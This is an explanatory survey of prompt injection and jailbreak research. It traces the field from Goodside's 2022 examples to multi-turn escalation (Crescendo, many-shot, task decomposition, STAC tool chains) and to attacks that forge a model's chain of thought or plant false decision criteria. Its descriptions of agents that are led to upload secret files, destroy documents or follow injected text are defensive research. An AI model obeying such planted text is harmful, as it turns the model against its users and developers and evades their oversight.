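# From Single-Prompt Injection to Multi-Step, Multi-Vector Attacks on AI Systems

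## What a prompt injection is

Prompt injection is an attack on software that runs on a large language model, a program that reads text and writes text in reply. An attacker puts an instruction in text that the model will read, and the model follows it instead of the developer's or user's instructions. The name dates from September 2022, when the usual target was a simple chatbot and the usual result was a silly answer. Language models have since begun to read email, browse the web and run commands on computers, so attackers can now use the same flaw for theft and sabotage, sometimes over many steps and through several channels.

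OWASP, a non-profit that ranks software security risks, has ranked prompt injection first in every edition of its list for language-model applications since 2023, according to *SoK* (Damianakis and Psounis, 2026), a survey of how attackers build injections. The survey also cites a scan of 1.2 billion web addresses that found over 12,000 injections, or roughly one per 100,000 addresses. Injections are therefore still rare, but Google measured a 32% rise in malicious ones between November 2025 and February 2026.

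### One context for everything

Everything a language model reads before producing its next output, both instructions and material to work on, arrives as one sequence of text called the context. Damianakis and Psounis write the context as C = (s, u, d), where s is the system prompt, u is the user's message and d is the data. The system prompt comes first and contains the developer's standing instructions. The data includes web pages, documents, emails, tool outputs, messages from other models and notes that the application saved earlier. The model should obey s and u and treat d only as material to work on.

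Suppose a developer builds a translation tool and uses the system prompt to instruct the model to translate whatever the user enters into French. A user enters a short text about Norway that includes an instruction to skip the translation and name the country's capital. The tool should translate that instruction into French along with the rest of the text. If it prints "Oslo" instead, the instruction in the text has overridden the developer's. This result is harmless, but serious attacks use the same mechanism. Both instructions are English imperatives in the same sequence, and no component outside the model checks which one it should follow, so the outcome depends only on the model's training.

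*The Landscape of Prompt Injection Threats in LLM Agents* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes the markers developers use to separate system text from data in agents, which are language models that act in a loop by calling tools such as search or a terminal. These markers do not isolate the text they label, because the model still processes the whole context as a single sequence, and untrusted text can imitate trusted text. In an agent, the problem grows with every step because the result of each tool call is added to the context before the model chooses its next action. After a dozen steps, much of what the model reads may come from people unknown to both the developer and the user.

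### The origin of the name

In September 2022, Riley Goodside posted examples on Twitter in which GPT-3, OpenAI's language model at the time, abandoned a translation task because the text it was given to translate contained an instruction to do so. He then added a warning to his own instructions that the text might contain tricks and that the model must ignore them. GPT-3 followed the same instruction in the text again.

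The software developer Simon Willison named the attack on 12 September 2022. In *Prompt injection attacks against GPT-3*, Willison (2022) compared it to SQL injection, an old flaw in software that uses databases. A program with that flaw builds a database command by joining the user's input to its own text, so the database also executes commands contained in the input. Applications built on GPT-3 similarly added whatever the user typed to the end of a fixed instruction. Developers can reliably prevent SQL injection by sending the command and the input separately. Willison hoped for a similar remedy for language models, but by April 2023 he thought it extremely difficult, perhaps impossible, with their existing architecture.

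Prompt injection resembles SQL injection more in its cause than in its consequences. *The Promptware Kill Chain* (Brodt, Feldman and colleagues, 2026) points out that SQL injection mostly stays inside the database, while prompt injection can reach anything the application has permission to access. The outcome of a prompt injection also varies between runs because the model's output varies.

Within days, users attacked a recruitment startup's Twitter bot, which used GPT-3 to answer any post mentioning remote work. They got it to recite its own instructions and make threats against the president.

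Others had found the flaw earlier. Preamble's *Declassifying the Responsible Disclosure of the Prompt Injection Attack Vulnerability of GPT-3* (2022) describes a private report that the company sent to OpenAI on 3 May 2022. This is the company's own account of being first, but *Evaluating the Susceptibility of Pre-Trained Language Models via Handcrafted Adversarial Examples* (Branch, Cefalu and colleagues, 2022), which Preamble presents as its own paper, has a submission date of 5 September, a week before Willison's post.

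In November 2022, *Ignore Previous Prompt* (Perez and Ribeiro, 2022) measured the success rates of goal hijacking, in which the attacker makes the model print a chosen string, and prompt leaking, in which the attacker makes it reveal its system prompt. The paper's tool, PromptInject, assembled attacks from interchangeable parts, such as an override phrase, a run of separator characters and the string to print, and tried them on 35 application prompts from OpenAI's page of examples. Hijacking with the paper's standard string succeeded in up to 58.6% of cases and leaking in up to 23.6%. The wording of the attack mattered a great deal. Asking the model to print its instructions leaked them 2.9% of the time, while asking it to spell-check them leaked them 23.6% of the time.

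Perez and Ribeiro tested five versions of GPT-3 and found the newest easiest to hijack, with attacks succeeding 58.6% of the time, compared with 13.8% for the least capable version. They concluded that more capable models are more vulnerable. Five versions of one model are weak evidence for a general rule, and vulnerability did not rise consistently with capability among the middle three. Still, a plausible explanation is that a model that is better at following instructions is also better at following an attacker's instructions.

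### When the user becomes the victim

In all of these cases the attacker was the user, who typed the text into u. This is called direct injection. Vice reported that Kevin Liu, a Stanford student, used direct injection on Bing Chat, Microsoft's search chatbot, to extract its initial prompt and its internal codename, Sydney. The attack exposed Microsoft's secret but posed little risk to other users.

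*Not what you've signed up for* (Greshake, Endres and colleagues, 2023) describes indirect injection, in which the attacker plants the text in something the model will read on behalf of somebody else, such as a web page or an email. The text enters through d, so the attacker doesn't need to take part in the conversation. The user is innocent and is usually the victim.

Their best-known test used a sidebar in the Edge browser where Bing Chat could read whatever page the user had open. The researchers put instructions in an HTML comment, which is part of a page's code but is not displayed by the browser, and kept the page on their own machine so that no stranger would come across it. One of them then played the user and asked about the next day's weather. Bing Chat answered, then asked about the user's plans and work. When the user said they were a journalist, it asked whether they wrote under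 their real name. After the user gave a name, it urged them to follow a link with a code that it claimed to have generated from that name. The hidden instructions were to be persuasive without raising suspicion, but they did not specify how. According to the demonstration site, *Turning Bing Chat into a Data Pirate*, the user only had to talk to Bing Chat while the page was open, without asking about the page.

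Greshake and colleagues gave no success rates for these demonstrations, which show that the attack was possible against a product in public use but not how often it would have worked. In their tests on GitHub Copilot, a code-completion tool, injections were much less effective inside a larger project. Whatever the success rate, indirect injection changes who gets hurt, because a direct injection requires an attacker for every conversation, while a single poisoned page can reach every user whose application retrieves it. Research has also shifted towards indirect injection. Wang and colleagues collected 37 attack papers up to October 2025 and count 17 on direct injection and 20 on indirect, with the work on agents leaning towards indirect.

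Greshake and colleagues already described a case that is hard to classify as direct or indirect injection. An attacker's website adds text to whatever a visitor copies from it, and the visitor pastes the result into ChatGPT. The added text arrives in the user's own message, as in a direct injection, but the attacker wrote it and the user is the victim, as in an indirect one. Classifying the attack as indirect seems better for judging harm, because the attacker exploits the user's trust.

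### Injection and jailbreak

A jailbreak is an attack on a model's safety training, meant to make the model produce what it was trained to refuse. People have confused jailbreaks with prompt injection from early on. Vice described role-play jailbreaks of Bing Chat as direct prompt injection. In *Prompt Injection VS Jailbreaking*, Schulhoff (2024) admitted that he had long regarded jailbreaking as a subset of injection, until an argument online changed his mind. A month later, Willison (2024) complained that people kept using his term "prompt injection" to mean jailbreaking. The security company Pillar Security writes that OWASP and MITRE ATLAS, a public catalogue of attacks on AI systems, both classify jailbreaks as a type of injection.

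Damianakis and Psounis define a jailbreak by its target, the safety training, and a prompt injection by how it works. In an injection, the attacker's text joins the instructions of an application or a user and overrides them, because the model fails to separate trusted instructions from untrusted input. By this definition, an attack with no application or user instructions to override is not an injection, however it is worded. Willison's definition, as quoted in *Prompt Injection versus Jailbreaking Definitions*, contains the same condition, since it requires that somebody has joined trusted and untrusted text.

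A prompt injection overrides instructions that someone else gave the model, while a jailbreak gets around the model's safety training. If an attacker persuades a shop's customer-support bot to recommend a competitor, that is only an injection, because the bot breaks the shop's rules but safety training doesn't forbid praising a rival firm. If the attacker instead wraps a forbidden request in a sentimental story and sends it to a model with no system prompt, that is only a jailbreak, because the request overrides no one's instructions. A retrieved web page can carry both. Greshake and colleagues noticed that Bing Chat ended the session when a user typed a known jailbreak, but followed the same kind of text when it read it on a page. The page displaced the user's request, which is injection, and used role-play to work against the safety training, which is jailbreaking. A filter deleted the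 most blatant outputs halfway through, but the model stayed in its role for the questions that followed.

The figures from *Ignore Previous Prompt* suggest that the two obstacles are separate. Hijacking succeeded 70.0% of the time when the string to print was harmless and 49.3% of the time when it was a violent slogan. The strings may have differed in other ways, but one would expect this gap if the violent slogan had to get past some safety training after the override had succeeded.

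*AI Safety Landscape for Large Language Models* (2024) instead distinguishes jailbreaks from injections by their disguise. A jailbreak presents a malicious prompt as benign, while an injection presents user input as a system-level instruction. This describes many attacks well enough, but it fits Goodside's first example poorly. His sentence worked by telling the model to ignore what came before, without pretending to come from the developer.

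Brodt and colleagues model an attack as a chain of seven stages, like a malware attack, and define injection as the first. It begins when the attacker tries to place the text, for instance by sending a calendar invitation, and is complete once the text is in the context. Jailbreaking, the second stage, means getting past any limit that would otherwise block the action. Those limits include the rules in an application's system prompt as well as the safety training, so their "jailbreak" is broader than that of Damianakis and Psounis. By Brodt and colleagues' definitions, the support bot that recommends a competitor has suffered an injection followed by a jailbreak. They also note that some attacks need no jailbreak, because the injected instruction may be for something the model does every day, such as forwarding an email.

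Suppose that a malicious email reaches an assistant's context and the assistant ignores it. A team that defines injection as a stage of an attack could report that the injection succeeded and the attack then stalled, while a team that defines it by mechanism could report that the injection failed, because the email overrode nothing. Stages are useful to an investigator who wants to know how far an intruder got. The mechanism is a safer basis for comparing tests because it ties the word to something observable in the model's behaviour. Arrival in the context is weak evidence about a model meant to read strangers' email.

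### The instruction hierarchy

Model developers have tried to supply the missing boundary by ranking the sources of text. Under the rule that Damianakis and Psounis take from OpenAI's Model Spec, a document on how its models should behave, text from a lower-ranking source must not by default override an instruction from a higher-ranking one, however authoritative the text sounds. They condense several vendors' documents into the following tiers, where MCP stands for Model Context Protocol, a standard for connecting models to outside tools.

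| Authority | Source of the text |
|---|---|
| Absolute | The model maker's hard rules and safety training |
| Full | System prompt of the platform or provider |
| High | The developer's prompt; formal descriptions of tools, except those that arrive over MCP |
| Medium | The user's messages and settings |
| Low or none, depending on the vendor | The model's own earlier replies and working notes |
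| None | Tool outputs, web pages, retrieved documents, uploaded files, messages from subordinate agents, tool descriptions over MCP, automatically saved memory, text quoted inside a user's message |

In this ranking, a jailbreak attacks the top tier. A direct injection lets a user's message override the developer's prompt, and an indirect injection lets text with no authority override the user, the developer or both. The last row also resolves the case of the pasted text, at least in principle, because a quotation inside a user's message does not inherit the user's rank.

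The tiers are a summary, not a formal standard, and vendors disagree about some of them. A more basic problem is that models learn the ranking in training and apply it imperfectly. *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, a paper by Charles Ye, Jasmine Cui and Dylan Hadfield-Menell that Willison reported on in June 2026, found that models judge who is speaking more by the style of a passage than by the tags around it. This limits how much a ranking of sources can help, since a model can mistake one source for another.

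A developer also cannot simply forbid the model to act on anything in the bottom row. Wang and colleagues stress that users often want an agent to take direction from what it finds, for example to follow a project's configuration file or to choose between two actions based on a document's contents. In such tasks, the model has to work out how far the user's permission extends, and an attacker can write text that appears to fall within it.

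### Red teams and probes

No one can tell from a model's design which texts will override its instructions, so developers have to find out by attacking it. Red teaming means attacking a system, with its owner's consent or in a test setting, to find its weaknesses before someone hostile does. A probe is one test attack, or one connected series of attack steps, against a given target. PromptInject was an early tool for producing probes. Each run combined one application prompt with one assembled attack and checked whether the model output the chosen string.

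Damianakis and Psounis give the attacker's problem a general form that also shows what a probe consists of. Let x be the injected text, k tokens long (tokens are the word fragments that a model reads), and let T(C, x) be the context once the attacker has placed x in it. The model produces a response R, and a fixed test, JUDGE, decides whether R achieves the attacker's objective O in violation of the rules in force. The attacker looks for the x that makes success most likely:

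sup over x of Pr[JUDGE(R, O) = true], with R drawn from LLM(T(C, x))

The formula contains a probability because a model can answer the same context differently each time, so one failed probe proves little. It also contains a judge, so somebody has to define success beforehand, and a careless definition makes the result unreliable however good the attack was. The range of x is far too large to test exhaustively. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are about 10^250 possible texts of only 50 tokens. A red team can therefore test only a sample, and a system that has withstood every probe so far may still be vulnerable to one that nobody has tried.

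## Attacks spread over a conversation

Perez and Ribeiro's tool put each attack into a single message. A multi-turn attack divides the attacker's goal among several messages, each of which may look acceptable alone. A turn is one message to the model and the model's reply. The best-studied multi-turn attacks are jailbreaks.

*MT-JailBench* (Zhang, Wei and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark for comparing attacks spread over a conversation, represents the reply at turn t as r_t = M(q_t | H_{t−1}), where M is the model, q_t is the new message and H_{t−1} is the conversation so far. Because the reply depends on both the message and the conversation, a filter that reads only q_t misses part of what the model responds to. For example, if a user asks for a paragraph "using it" and "it" refers to something that appears only in the model's previous answer, the filter can't tell whether the request is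 acceptable. Zhang and colleagues note that many safety mechanisms work best when the harmful intent is explicit and contained in one message.

### Gradual escalation

*Great, Now Write an Article About That* (Russinovich, Salem and Eldan, 2024) introduced an attack called Crescendo. The attacker opens with a harmless general question about the subject, then refers back to the model's answers and asks for a little more each time. Language models tend to continue patterns and to give weight to recent text, especially text they wrote themselves, so the model's own replies, more than the attacker's messages, lead it to comply. If the model refuses, the attacker edits the refused message and resends it, which removes the refusal from the conversation.

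The researchers used a mild example to test how much the earlier turns matter on Llama 2 70B, an open model whose output probabilities they could read. The attacker wanted a paragraph containing a certain swear word, and asked first for a short history of English profanity, then for a history of the word, and then for a paragraph using "it". The researchers estimated compliance from the probability that the reply would begin with "Sure" rather than "I", which usually opened a refusal. The estimated success rate of the last message was 99.9% with both earlier turns in place. It dropped to 17.3% without the opening question, even though the model had already written the history of the word. When the researchers kept both turns but replaced "it" with "the f-word", so that the user spelled out the request instead of referring to the model's own text, the rate fell below 1%.

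They also gave the model its last answer one sentence at a time. The probability of compliance rose as the sentences accumulated, except at a sentence acknowledging that the word was controversial. It still reached 100% after they removed the most influential sentence, so no single sentence was responsible.

In 2024, an automated version of Crescendo, in which GPT-4 wrote the attacker's messages, succeeded in 56.2% of conversations with GPT-4 on a set of 50 harmful tasks. Newer models resist better. In Zhang and colleagues' tests, Crescendo elicited 74.2% of 159 harmful behaviours from GPT-4o but only 24.1% from GPT-5, though OpenAI's safety classifiers may account for part of the difference. They also improved the attack by combining Crescendo's way of writing messages with another attack's rules for revising them and starting over. The hybrid outperformed both original attacks on 19 of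 21 models.

Defences built for single messages can also fail against multi-turn attacks. *A Representation Engineering Perspective on the Effectiveness of Multi-Turn Jailbreaks* (2025) tested Crescendo on a model with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's internal activity when it heads towards harmful output. An automated scorer counted 54.2% of the attacks as successful. Its results did not always match the researchers' criteria, so they ran five attacks by hand to confirm that the method worked.

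Influence can also build up over more than one conversation. *Bad Memory* (Gadgil, Alexander and colleagues, 2026) describes Crescendo as the conversational analogue of injections that survive in an agent's files from one session to the next.

### Many examples in one context

Many-shot jailbreaking also uses earlier text to change the model's behaviour, but it needs only one message. The attacker writes a long fictitious dialogue in which an assistant answers one harmful question after another, then adds the real question at the end. Each invented exchange is a "shot". Because the attack is single-turn, a filter that checks one message at a time can check all of it. Chat products such as ChatGPT do not let users insert a false history, so the basic version requires API access.

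Anil, Durmus and colleagues (2024), in *Many-shot Jailbreaking*, found that the attack did not work at all on Anthropic's Claude 2.0 with 5 examples and worked consistently with 256. The examples did not have to match the topic of the real question, provided they were diverse. Success followed a power law in the number of examples, n:

−E[log P(harmful response | n examples)] = C·n^(−α) + K

The left-hand side falls as the harmful response becomes more likely. C sets its starting level, α sets how quickly it falls, and K is a floor. If K is 0 and α is 0.5, quadrupling the number of examples halves the left-hand side, which raises the chance of the harmful response from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100. Quadrupling the number again raises the chance to 1 in 10.

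Anil and colleagues found that ordinary safety training made harmful replies less likely at the start but did not reduce α. In the example above, training that doubled C would force the attacker to use four times as many examples, which delays the attack without preventing it. The researchers saw similar curves when models learned harmless tasks from examples in the context. If the attack relies on the same mechanism as this learning, developers may find it hard to block the attack without damaging the model's ability to learn from context.

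Filtering or changing the prompt may work better than training. DIGIT, a news site, quoted Anthropic as saying that one such technique cut the attack's success rate from 61% to 2% in one case. Later results on open models are mixed. *Mitigating Many-Shot Jailbreaking* (2025) reproduced the power law on Llama 3.1 8B, a small model from Meta. *PANDAS* (2025), which refines the attack, achieved success rates above 60% on the same model with 64 examples, but found that adding examples does not always make the attack more successful. The paper suggests that developers may have trained some newer models against many-shot attacks of particular lengths.

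### A harmful task in harmless parts

In a decomposition attack, the attacker splits a harmful task into harmless subtasks and has a model complete each one. The attacker can keep the overall plan private and use a new conversation for every subtask, unlike in Crescendo, which depends on the model remembering the conversation.

In *Hidden in Plain Sight*, Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026) built a benchmark of 253 harmful tasks for agents that work with databases, code repositories, messaging and cloud storage. One example is an instruction to insert a backdated row into an audit log. Inserting a row is routine and a date is harmless, but a safety filter readily blocks the combination. They therefore used GPT-4o to split each task into about six subtasks, so that no single instruction contained both the operation and the value that made it harmful. Agents refused the whole tasks at high rates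 but refused the split versions much less often.

Three guard models, which classify text as safe or unsafe, labelled about 97% of the subtasks benign when given each one alone. If the flags on the other 3% were independent of one another, about one task in six would still have had at least one subtask flagged, which might be enough for a developer who investigates every flag.

Kothamasu and colleagues used only tasks that a weak model without safety training could not complete, because otherwise the attacker could give the whole job to such a model. They also discuss a defence that stores a user's recent queries and checks them together. An attacker can evade it by using several accounts or by sending the subtasks to different companies' models. They cite a real espionage campaign, which Anthropic disclosed in November 2025, in which attackers divided a cyberattack into subtasks for Anthropic's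 coding agent, Claude Code.

### Chains of permitted tool calls

*STAC* (Li, He and colleagues, 2025), short for sequential tool attack chaining, applies the same idea to an agent's actions within one conversation. In its example, an attacker who wants to destroy an important document asks the agent to compress the file to save space, then to delete the uncompressed duplicate, and finally to clear out all the old archives. Each request could be legitimate on its own, but together they destroy the document. Access rules that examine one call at a time would allow all three. Ranking the sources of text doesn't help either, because every request comes from the user, whom the agent is supposed to obey.

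Li and colleagues generated such chains automatically. A generator model plans two to six tool calls, of which only the last is harmful. A verifier runs each call in the target environment and repairs any that fail. A prompt writer then writes plausible user messages leading to every call except the last. The agent under test receives this conversation as if it had already taken place, and a planner model has up to three turns to get the agent to make the final call.

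The attack succeeded 91.2% of the time on average across 483 cases and eight agents. Seven agents exceeded 90%. The exception was Magistral Small, which sometimes lacked the skill to complete the task. Agents refused in fewer than 4% of cases. All eight models, including GPT-4.1, date from mid-2025 or earlier.

The conditions favoured the attacker. The planner knew the tools and data in advance, GPT-4.1 both planned the attacks and judged them, and the tested agents had not performed the early steps themselves. Li and colleagues reply that a real attacker could also fabricate a history, for instance through a compromised account. On real file and browser tools, where the attacker saw only the tools' descriptions, the attack succeeded 35.5% of the time against GPT-4.1, compared with 12.5% for an attacker that improvised without a prepared chain. The comparison covers only 32 tasks, but it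 suggests that the chain helps even where the headline success rate does not hold.

Li and colleagues tried to defend against these attacks by instructing GPT-4.1 to weigh the harms and benefits of each call in light of the whole conversation so far. The attack's success rate on the first attempt at the final call fell from 87.4% to 58.6%, but by the third attempt it was back to 86.7%. Oddly, telling the planner the exact wording of the defence made the attack less successful, by 7 percentage points in this case. The planner began making arguments to get around the defence, which alerted the agent, and the conversation no longer flowed naturally enough to make the last request seem ordinary.

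Such tests have to judge success by what the agent did, because its final message can be misleading. In *SoK: Rethinking Jailbreaking in the Era of Agentic AI*, Mia, Wu and colleagues (2026) found that a defence can suppress an unsafe final response while the agent's planning, memory or tool use remains compromised.

### More turns or more tries

Li and colleagues also tested the final request without the earlier turns. On 390 cases it succeeded 72.8% of the time, compared with 95.1% for the full attack, and they attribute the difference to the earlier turns. But the full attack got up to three attempts and the final request alone got only one. Across all eight agents, success rose from 80.0% on the first attempt to 91.2% by the third, so some of the 22-point gap probably comes from the extra attempts.

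Some researchers argued in 2025 that much of the apparent power of multi-turn attacks comes from repetition. A model answers differently each time, so a long conversation gives the attacker many chances, and a series of separate single messages might work as well. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024) found that success rises in a power-law-like way with the number of single-turn attempts. The 2024 results for Crescendo on GPT-4 also show the effect of repetition. PAIR, an attack that repeatedly refines a prompt, succeeded in 40.0% of runs, but at least one of ten runs succeeded on 76.0% of tasks, compared with 56.2% for a single run of Crescendo. With ten runs each, Crescendo was still ahead, at 98.0%.

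Comparisons that favour multi-turn attacks vary in quality. *M2S* (2025) cites success rates above 70% for human multi-turn attacks, against single digits for automated single-turn ones, but human skill could explain much of that gap. Its own method condenses multi-turn jailbreaks into one prompt, which suggests that some of them do not need multiple turns. *MultiBreak* (2026) compares the two more fairly, using the same harmful goals and one attempt per attack, and still finds more weaknesses with multi-turn attacks. However, it counts a six-turn conversation as one attempt, even though the attacker sends six messages. *SEMA* (2026) writes the whole conversation in advance, without seeing the model's replies, so it cannot benefit from revising messages after a refusal. It still reports the highest single-attempt success rate among the methods it compares.

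To measure how the message limit affects an attack's success, Zhang and colleagues ran five multi-turn attacks with their original settings, which allowed up to 50 messages, and again with at most 10. They also checked how often three automated judges agreed that an attack had succeeded. The table gives success rates against GPT-5.

| Attack | Original budget, own judge | At most 10 messages, own judge | At most 10 messages, all three judges |
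|---|---|---|---|
| Chain of Attack | 81.1% | 45.9% | 11.3% |
| Foot-In-The-Door | 71.1% | 65.4% | 7.6% |
| X-Teaming | 56.6% | 31.8% | 25.2% |
| ActorBreaker | 35.2% | 15.1% | 10.7% |
| Crescendo | 24.1% | 24.8% | 18.3% |

Crescendo rises from last place to second, although its own results do not improve, because the other attacks depended more on large budgets or lenient judges. The highest published success rates are therefore poor evidence of how much conversation strengthens an attack. However, the test includes no single-turn attack, so it cannot show whether using several turns makes an attack more effective.

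To separate the two explanations, a researcher could give two attackers the same goals, target, judge and total number of messages. One would continue a conversation, while the other would start with an empty context each time but could still learn from earlier refusals. If they succeeded equally often at every message budget, the conversation itself would add nothing. Russinovich and colleagues' swear-word test isolates the conversation by removing an earlier turn and keeping the final message the same. Compliance fell from 99.9% to 17.3% with the same number of tries, so earlier turns can matter a great deal, at least for one mild request to a model from 2023. For seriously harmful requests to newer models, turns and tries probably both contribute, but how much each contributes is still uncertain.

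## Attacks on the model's reasoning

Crescendo works largely because a language model gives weight to text it wrote itself. Many current models write a lot of intermediate reasoning, called the chain of thought, before they answer or act. In it, a model might restate the request, compare two options and choose a tool. The chain of thought joins the context like any other text, so it affects what the model does next.

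Reasoning models learn to treat a tool's output as information and to act on the conclusions of their own chain of thought. If a model mistakes planted text for its own reasoning, the attacker doesn't need a good argument or more authority than the user, because the model acts as if it had already reached the planted conclusion.

"Emergent reasoning" could mean an ability that appeared in training without the developers aiming for it, or a plan that the model works out during an attack and that the attacker never wrote. In the first sense, "emergent" adds little to "learned in training" and is partly wrong, since developers now train models to reason on purpose. The second sense matters for security because a filter can't find a harmful plan in the attacker's text if the attacker didn't write one, but "worked out at run time" is a plainer term for it.

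### Imitated reasoning and imitated turns

Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues report in *GPT-Red* (2026) that GPT-Red, a model OpenAI trained to attack other models, found a way to plant false reasoning. It altered one search result that an agent was about to read, so that realistic content was followed by a passage resembling the agent's own chain of thought. The passage cited a nonexistent policy and contained reasoning about what the policy required, then ended with a command that would send out simulated user data. The agent referred to the passage as if it were its own earlier reasoning and ran the command. The attacker used crude overrides early in its training and fake chains of thought only later. Wallace and colleagues write that this style of attack works reliably against a wide range of models.

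Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Prompt Injection as Role Confusion*, discovered the same attack independently and explained why it works. In their version, CoT Forgery, a second model writes a justification for a harmful request in the target's reasoning style, and the attacker adds it to the request. They tried it on six OpenAI models with 313 harmful requests. Without the forgery, the models complied with 0–4% of the requests. With it, two open models and o4-mini complied with more than 80%, and three GPT-5 family models complied with 17–52%.

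Another test used agents that had access to a command line and a file of secrets. The agents had to summarise a web page that contained an instruction to upload the file. An ordinary injection, written as a fake user command, succeeded 0–2% of the time against every model except the smallest open one, where it reached 26%. Adding forged reasoning raised the rate to 56–70%.

The quality of the argument hardly mattered. Forgeries that gave absurd reasons, such as the colour of the user's shirt, succeeded 60% of the time, compared with 63% for plausible ones. Style mattered much more. When a second model rephrased the forgeries, keeping the argument but removing the target's verbal habits, their success rate fell from 61% to 10%.

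Rephrasing could have weakened the text in some other way, so Ye and colleagues also examined the models' internal activity. They put identical passages of neutral web text inside the tags for each role (system, user, reasoning, reply and tool output) and trained a simple classifier, called a probe, to identify the role from that activity. Because only the tags varied, the probe could learn only how tags affect the activity. Given a piece of text, the probe outputs the probability that the model represents it as belonging to a particular role.

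They then applied the probe to an ordinary conversation about gardening. The model's real reasoning scored 85% as reasoning with its tags, 83% without any tags, and 85% when the researchers wrapped the whole conversation in user tags. Style had the same internal effect as the tags and outweighed them when the two conflicted. Ye and colleagues call this role confusion.

In the attacks, forged reasoning scored 79% on average, compared with 68% for the model's genuine reasoning and 29% for the rephrased versions. Across 626 attempts, the success rate rose from 9% in the lowest-scoring group to 90% in the highest-scoring group. The researchers could measure the score before the model produced any output.

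Role confusion also explains injections that imitate an earlier turn of the conversation. Ye and colleagues hid one fixed command in web pages, using 212 wrappers. Some wrappers had fake chat headers, and others plainly stated that the text came from the user. In 1,000 attempts, the agent obeyed 2% of the time when the command scored lowest as user text and 70% when it scored highest. Every wrapper in the top 5% of scores claimed to come from the user. Imitated turns are a form of what Damianakis and Psounis (2026), in *AUTOPI*, call structural spoofing. They cite a Google test in which Gemini 3.8 Flash withstood a general attacker in 60% of scenarios, but withstood an attacker limited to imitated turns in only 36%.

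The experiments are good evidence that style affects who a model treats as the speaker. The evidence is weaker for the newest models, because the researchers probed only four models, with 20 to 120 billion parameters, and could not probe GPT-5.

Ye and colleagues go further and argue that models which resist injections do so by recognising familiar attacks, not by identifying where the text comes from. If so, a model trained to resist forged reasoning can do so only by distrusting its own reasoning too, because it cannot tell the two apart. It would then act less reliably on its own conclusions, and its chain of thought would be a worse guide to what it does next.

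### False criteria for a real task

An injection can also corrupt a model's decision without changing its task. Suppose a company uses a model to filter spam. An attacker could write an email that orders the model to mark it as safe, but the model may have learned to ignore commands in emails. The email could instead claim that only messages with active links now count as spam. A model that accepts this claim still filters spam, but it lets through a fraudulent message that has no link.

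*Reasoning Hijacking* (Liu, Tang and Tung, 2026) defines such attacks by three conditions: the task instruction stays the same, no injected text directly commands a label or a new task, and the model's final label changes. In the paper's method, an attacking model lists reasons why each labelled example deserves its label, and a clustering program reduces the reasons to 20 typical criteria per task. The attacking model then picks criteria that usually go with the correct label but that the target text does not meet. Finally, it writes a passage that presents these criteria as the rules, checks the target text against them one by one and arrives at the wrong label.

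The researchers tested the attack on spam, toxic comments and negative film reviews, and counted how many initially correct decisions it reversed. Against Gemma-3-27B, an open model from Google, it reversed 93.7% to 96.1% of them, depending on the task. A defensive instruction in the prompt made almost no difference. On film reviews, the same instruction cut the success rate of one conventional attack, which combines several ways of overriding the task, from 100% to 1.6%.

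Results were more mixed for StruQ and SecAlign, two defences that developers train into a model. StruQ trains the model to take instructions only from a marked channel, and SecAlign trains it to prefer answers that follow the legitimate instruction over those that follow an injected one. The table compares the false criteria with Topic Attack, which moves gradually from the subject of the text to a planted command.

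| Defence and task | False criteria | Topic Attack |
|---|---|---|
| StruQ, toxic comments | 47.3% | 12.3% |
| StruQ, film reviews | 56.1% | 7.2% |
| StruQ, spam | 58.9% | 39.6% |
| SecAlign, toxic comments | 15.2% | 15.4% |
| SecAlign, film reviews | 22.8% | 3.4% |
| SecAlign, spam | 55.3% | 84.8% |

Liu and colleagues conclude that defences against new goals are less effective against false criteria. Their results support this for StruQ, but under SecAlign, attacks using false criteria have no advantage over those using new goals for toxic comments, and work less well for spam.

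The spam filter's prompt also included small extra instructions, such as a required output format, to test whether the model kept its original task. The model used the required format 98% of the time under the reasoning attack, but only 24% to 49% of the time under conventional attacks, because those largely made it abandon the prompt. A developer who monitors only whether the model is still doing its job would therefore probably miss the reasoning attack. A defence that tracks the model's attention might catch it, because attention still shifted measurably from the trusted instruction to the injected text.

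The attacker also needs little knowledge of the victim's data. The attack reversed 97.9% of the filter's correct decisions on real emails when its criteria came from 1,000 model-generated emails, slightly more than when they came from real ones.

False criteria account for only part of the effect. When the researchers kept the criteria but removed the step-by-step check, success against the undefended Gemma model fell to between 45.5% and 58.2%. The full attack therefore also depends on supplying reasoning for the model to adopt, much as CoT Forgery does. The attack nearly breaks its own second condition, because the planted reasoning ends with the label the attacker wants.

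Each of these tests involves a single classification. An agent applies criteria throughout a longer task, such as when it chooses a supplier or decides whether a payment needs approval, so it probably has the same weakness. Liu and colleagues did not test this, and they warn that their results may not carry over to multi-step agents.

Mao, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Stop Fixating on Prompts*, did test agents, but they use "reasoning hijacking" to mean something different. Their attacker can read an agent's memory and add a few malicious entries to it. The method identifies the words in a user's request that most influence the answer and uses them as triggers. It then trains a small scoring model to prefer poisoned answers to harmless ones, and uses it to choose among several candidate answers. A further stage, "constraint tightening", optimises the triggers to retrieve the poisoned entries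 rather than the harmless ones. It does not tighten the constraints on the agent's plan, although the name might suggest that.

With GPT-5 as the agent's model, human reviewers judged the attack successful in 65.8% of cases on a set of general-knowledge questions, compared with 54.6% for AgentPoison, an earlier attack on agents' memory. The agent scored 71.9% on the questions, compared with 72.3% without an attack, so a developer who checked only the quality of the answers would notice little. However, an attacker who controls only a web page has no access to the agent's memory, so these figures apply to an agent that someone has already partly compromised.

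### Plans that the victim model works out

To forge useful reasoning or false criteria, an attacker has to know roughly what the application does and what to make it do instead. Without that knowledge, the attacker can leave the plan unspecified and have the victim model work it out. Greshake and colleagues already did this on a small scale with their hidden page for Bing Chat.

*A Jailbroken GenAI Model Can Cause Substantial Harm*, a 2024 paper by Stav Cohen, Ron Bitton and Ben Nassi, describes an attack called an Advanced PromptWare Threat (APwT), designed for applications whose inner workings the attacker does not know. The attacker's text takes the model through six steps: getting past its restrictions, analysing the application's context, identifying valuable assets, thinking of possible malicious actions, choosing one and carrying it out. In a demonstration against a shopping chatbot,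 the attack could change database tables, which might give the attacker unauthorised discounts.

In an ordinary intrusion, attackers study the target before they break in. Brodt and colleagues point out that this order reverses when an injected prompt makes the model do the reconnaissance, meaning the search for what is present and what is worth attacking. The search then happens after the prompt has entered the model's context and after any jailbreak. The model is well suited to this search because its context may already contain the system prompt, descriptions of the available tools and some of the user's data.

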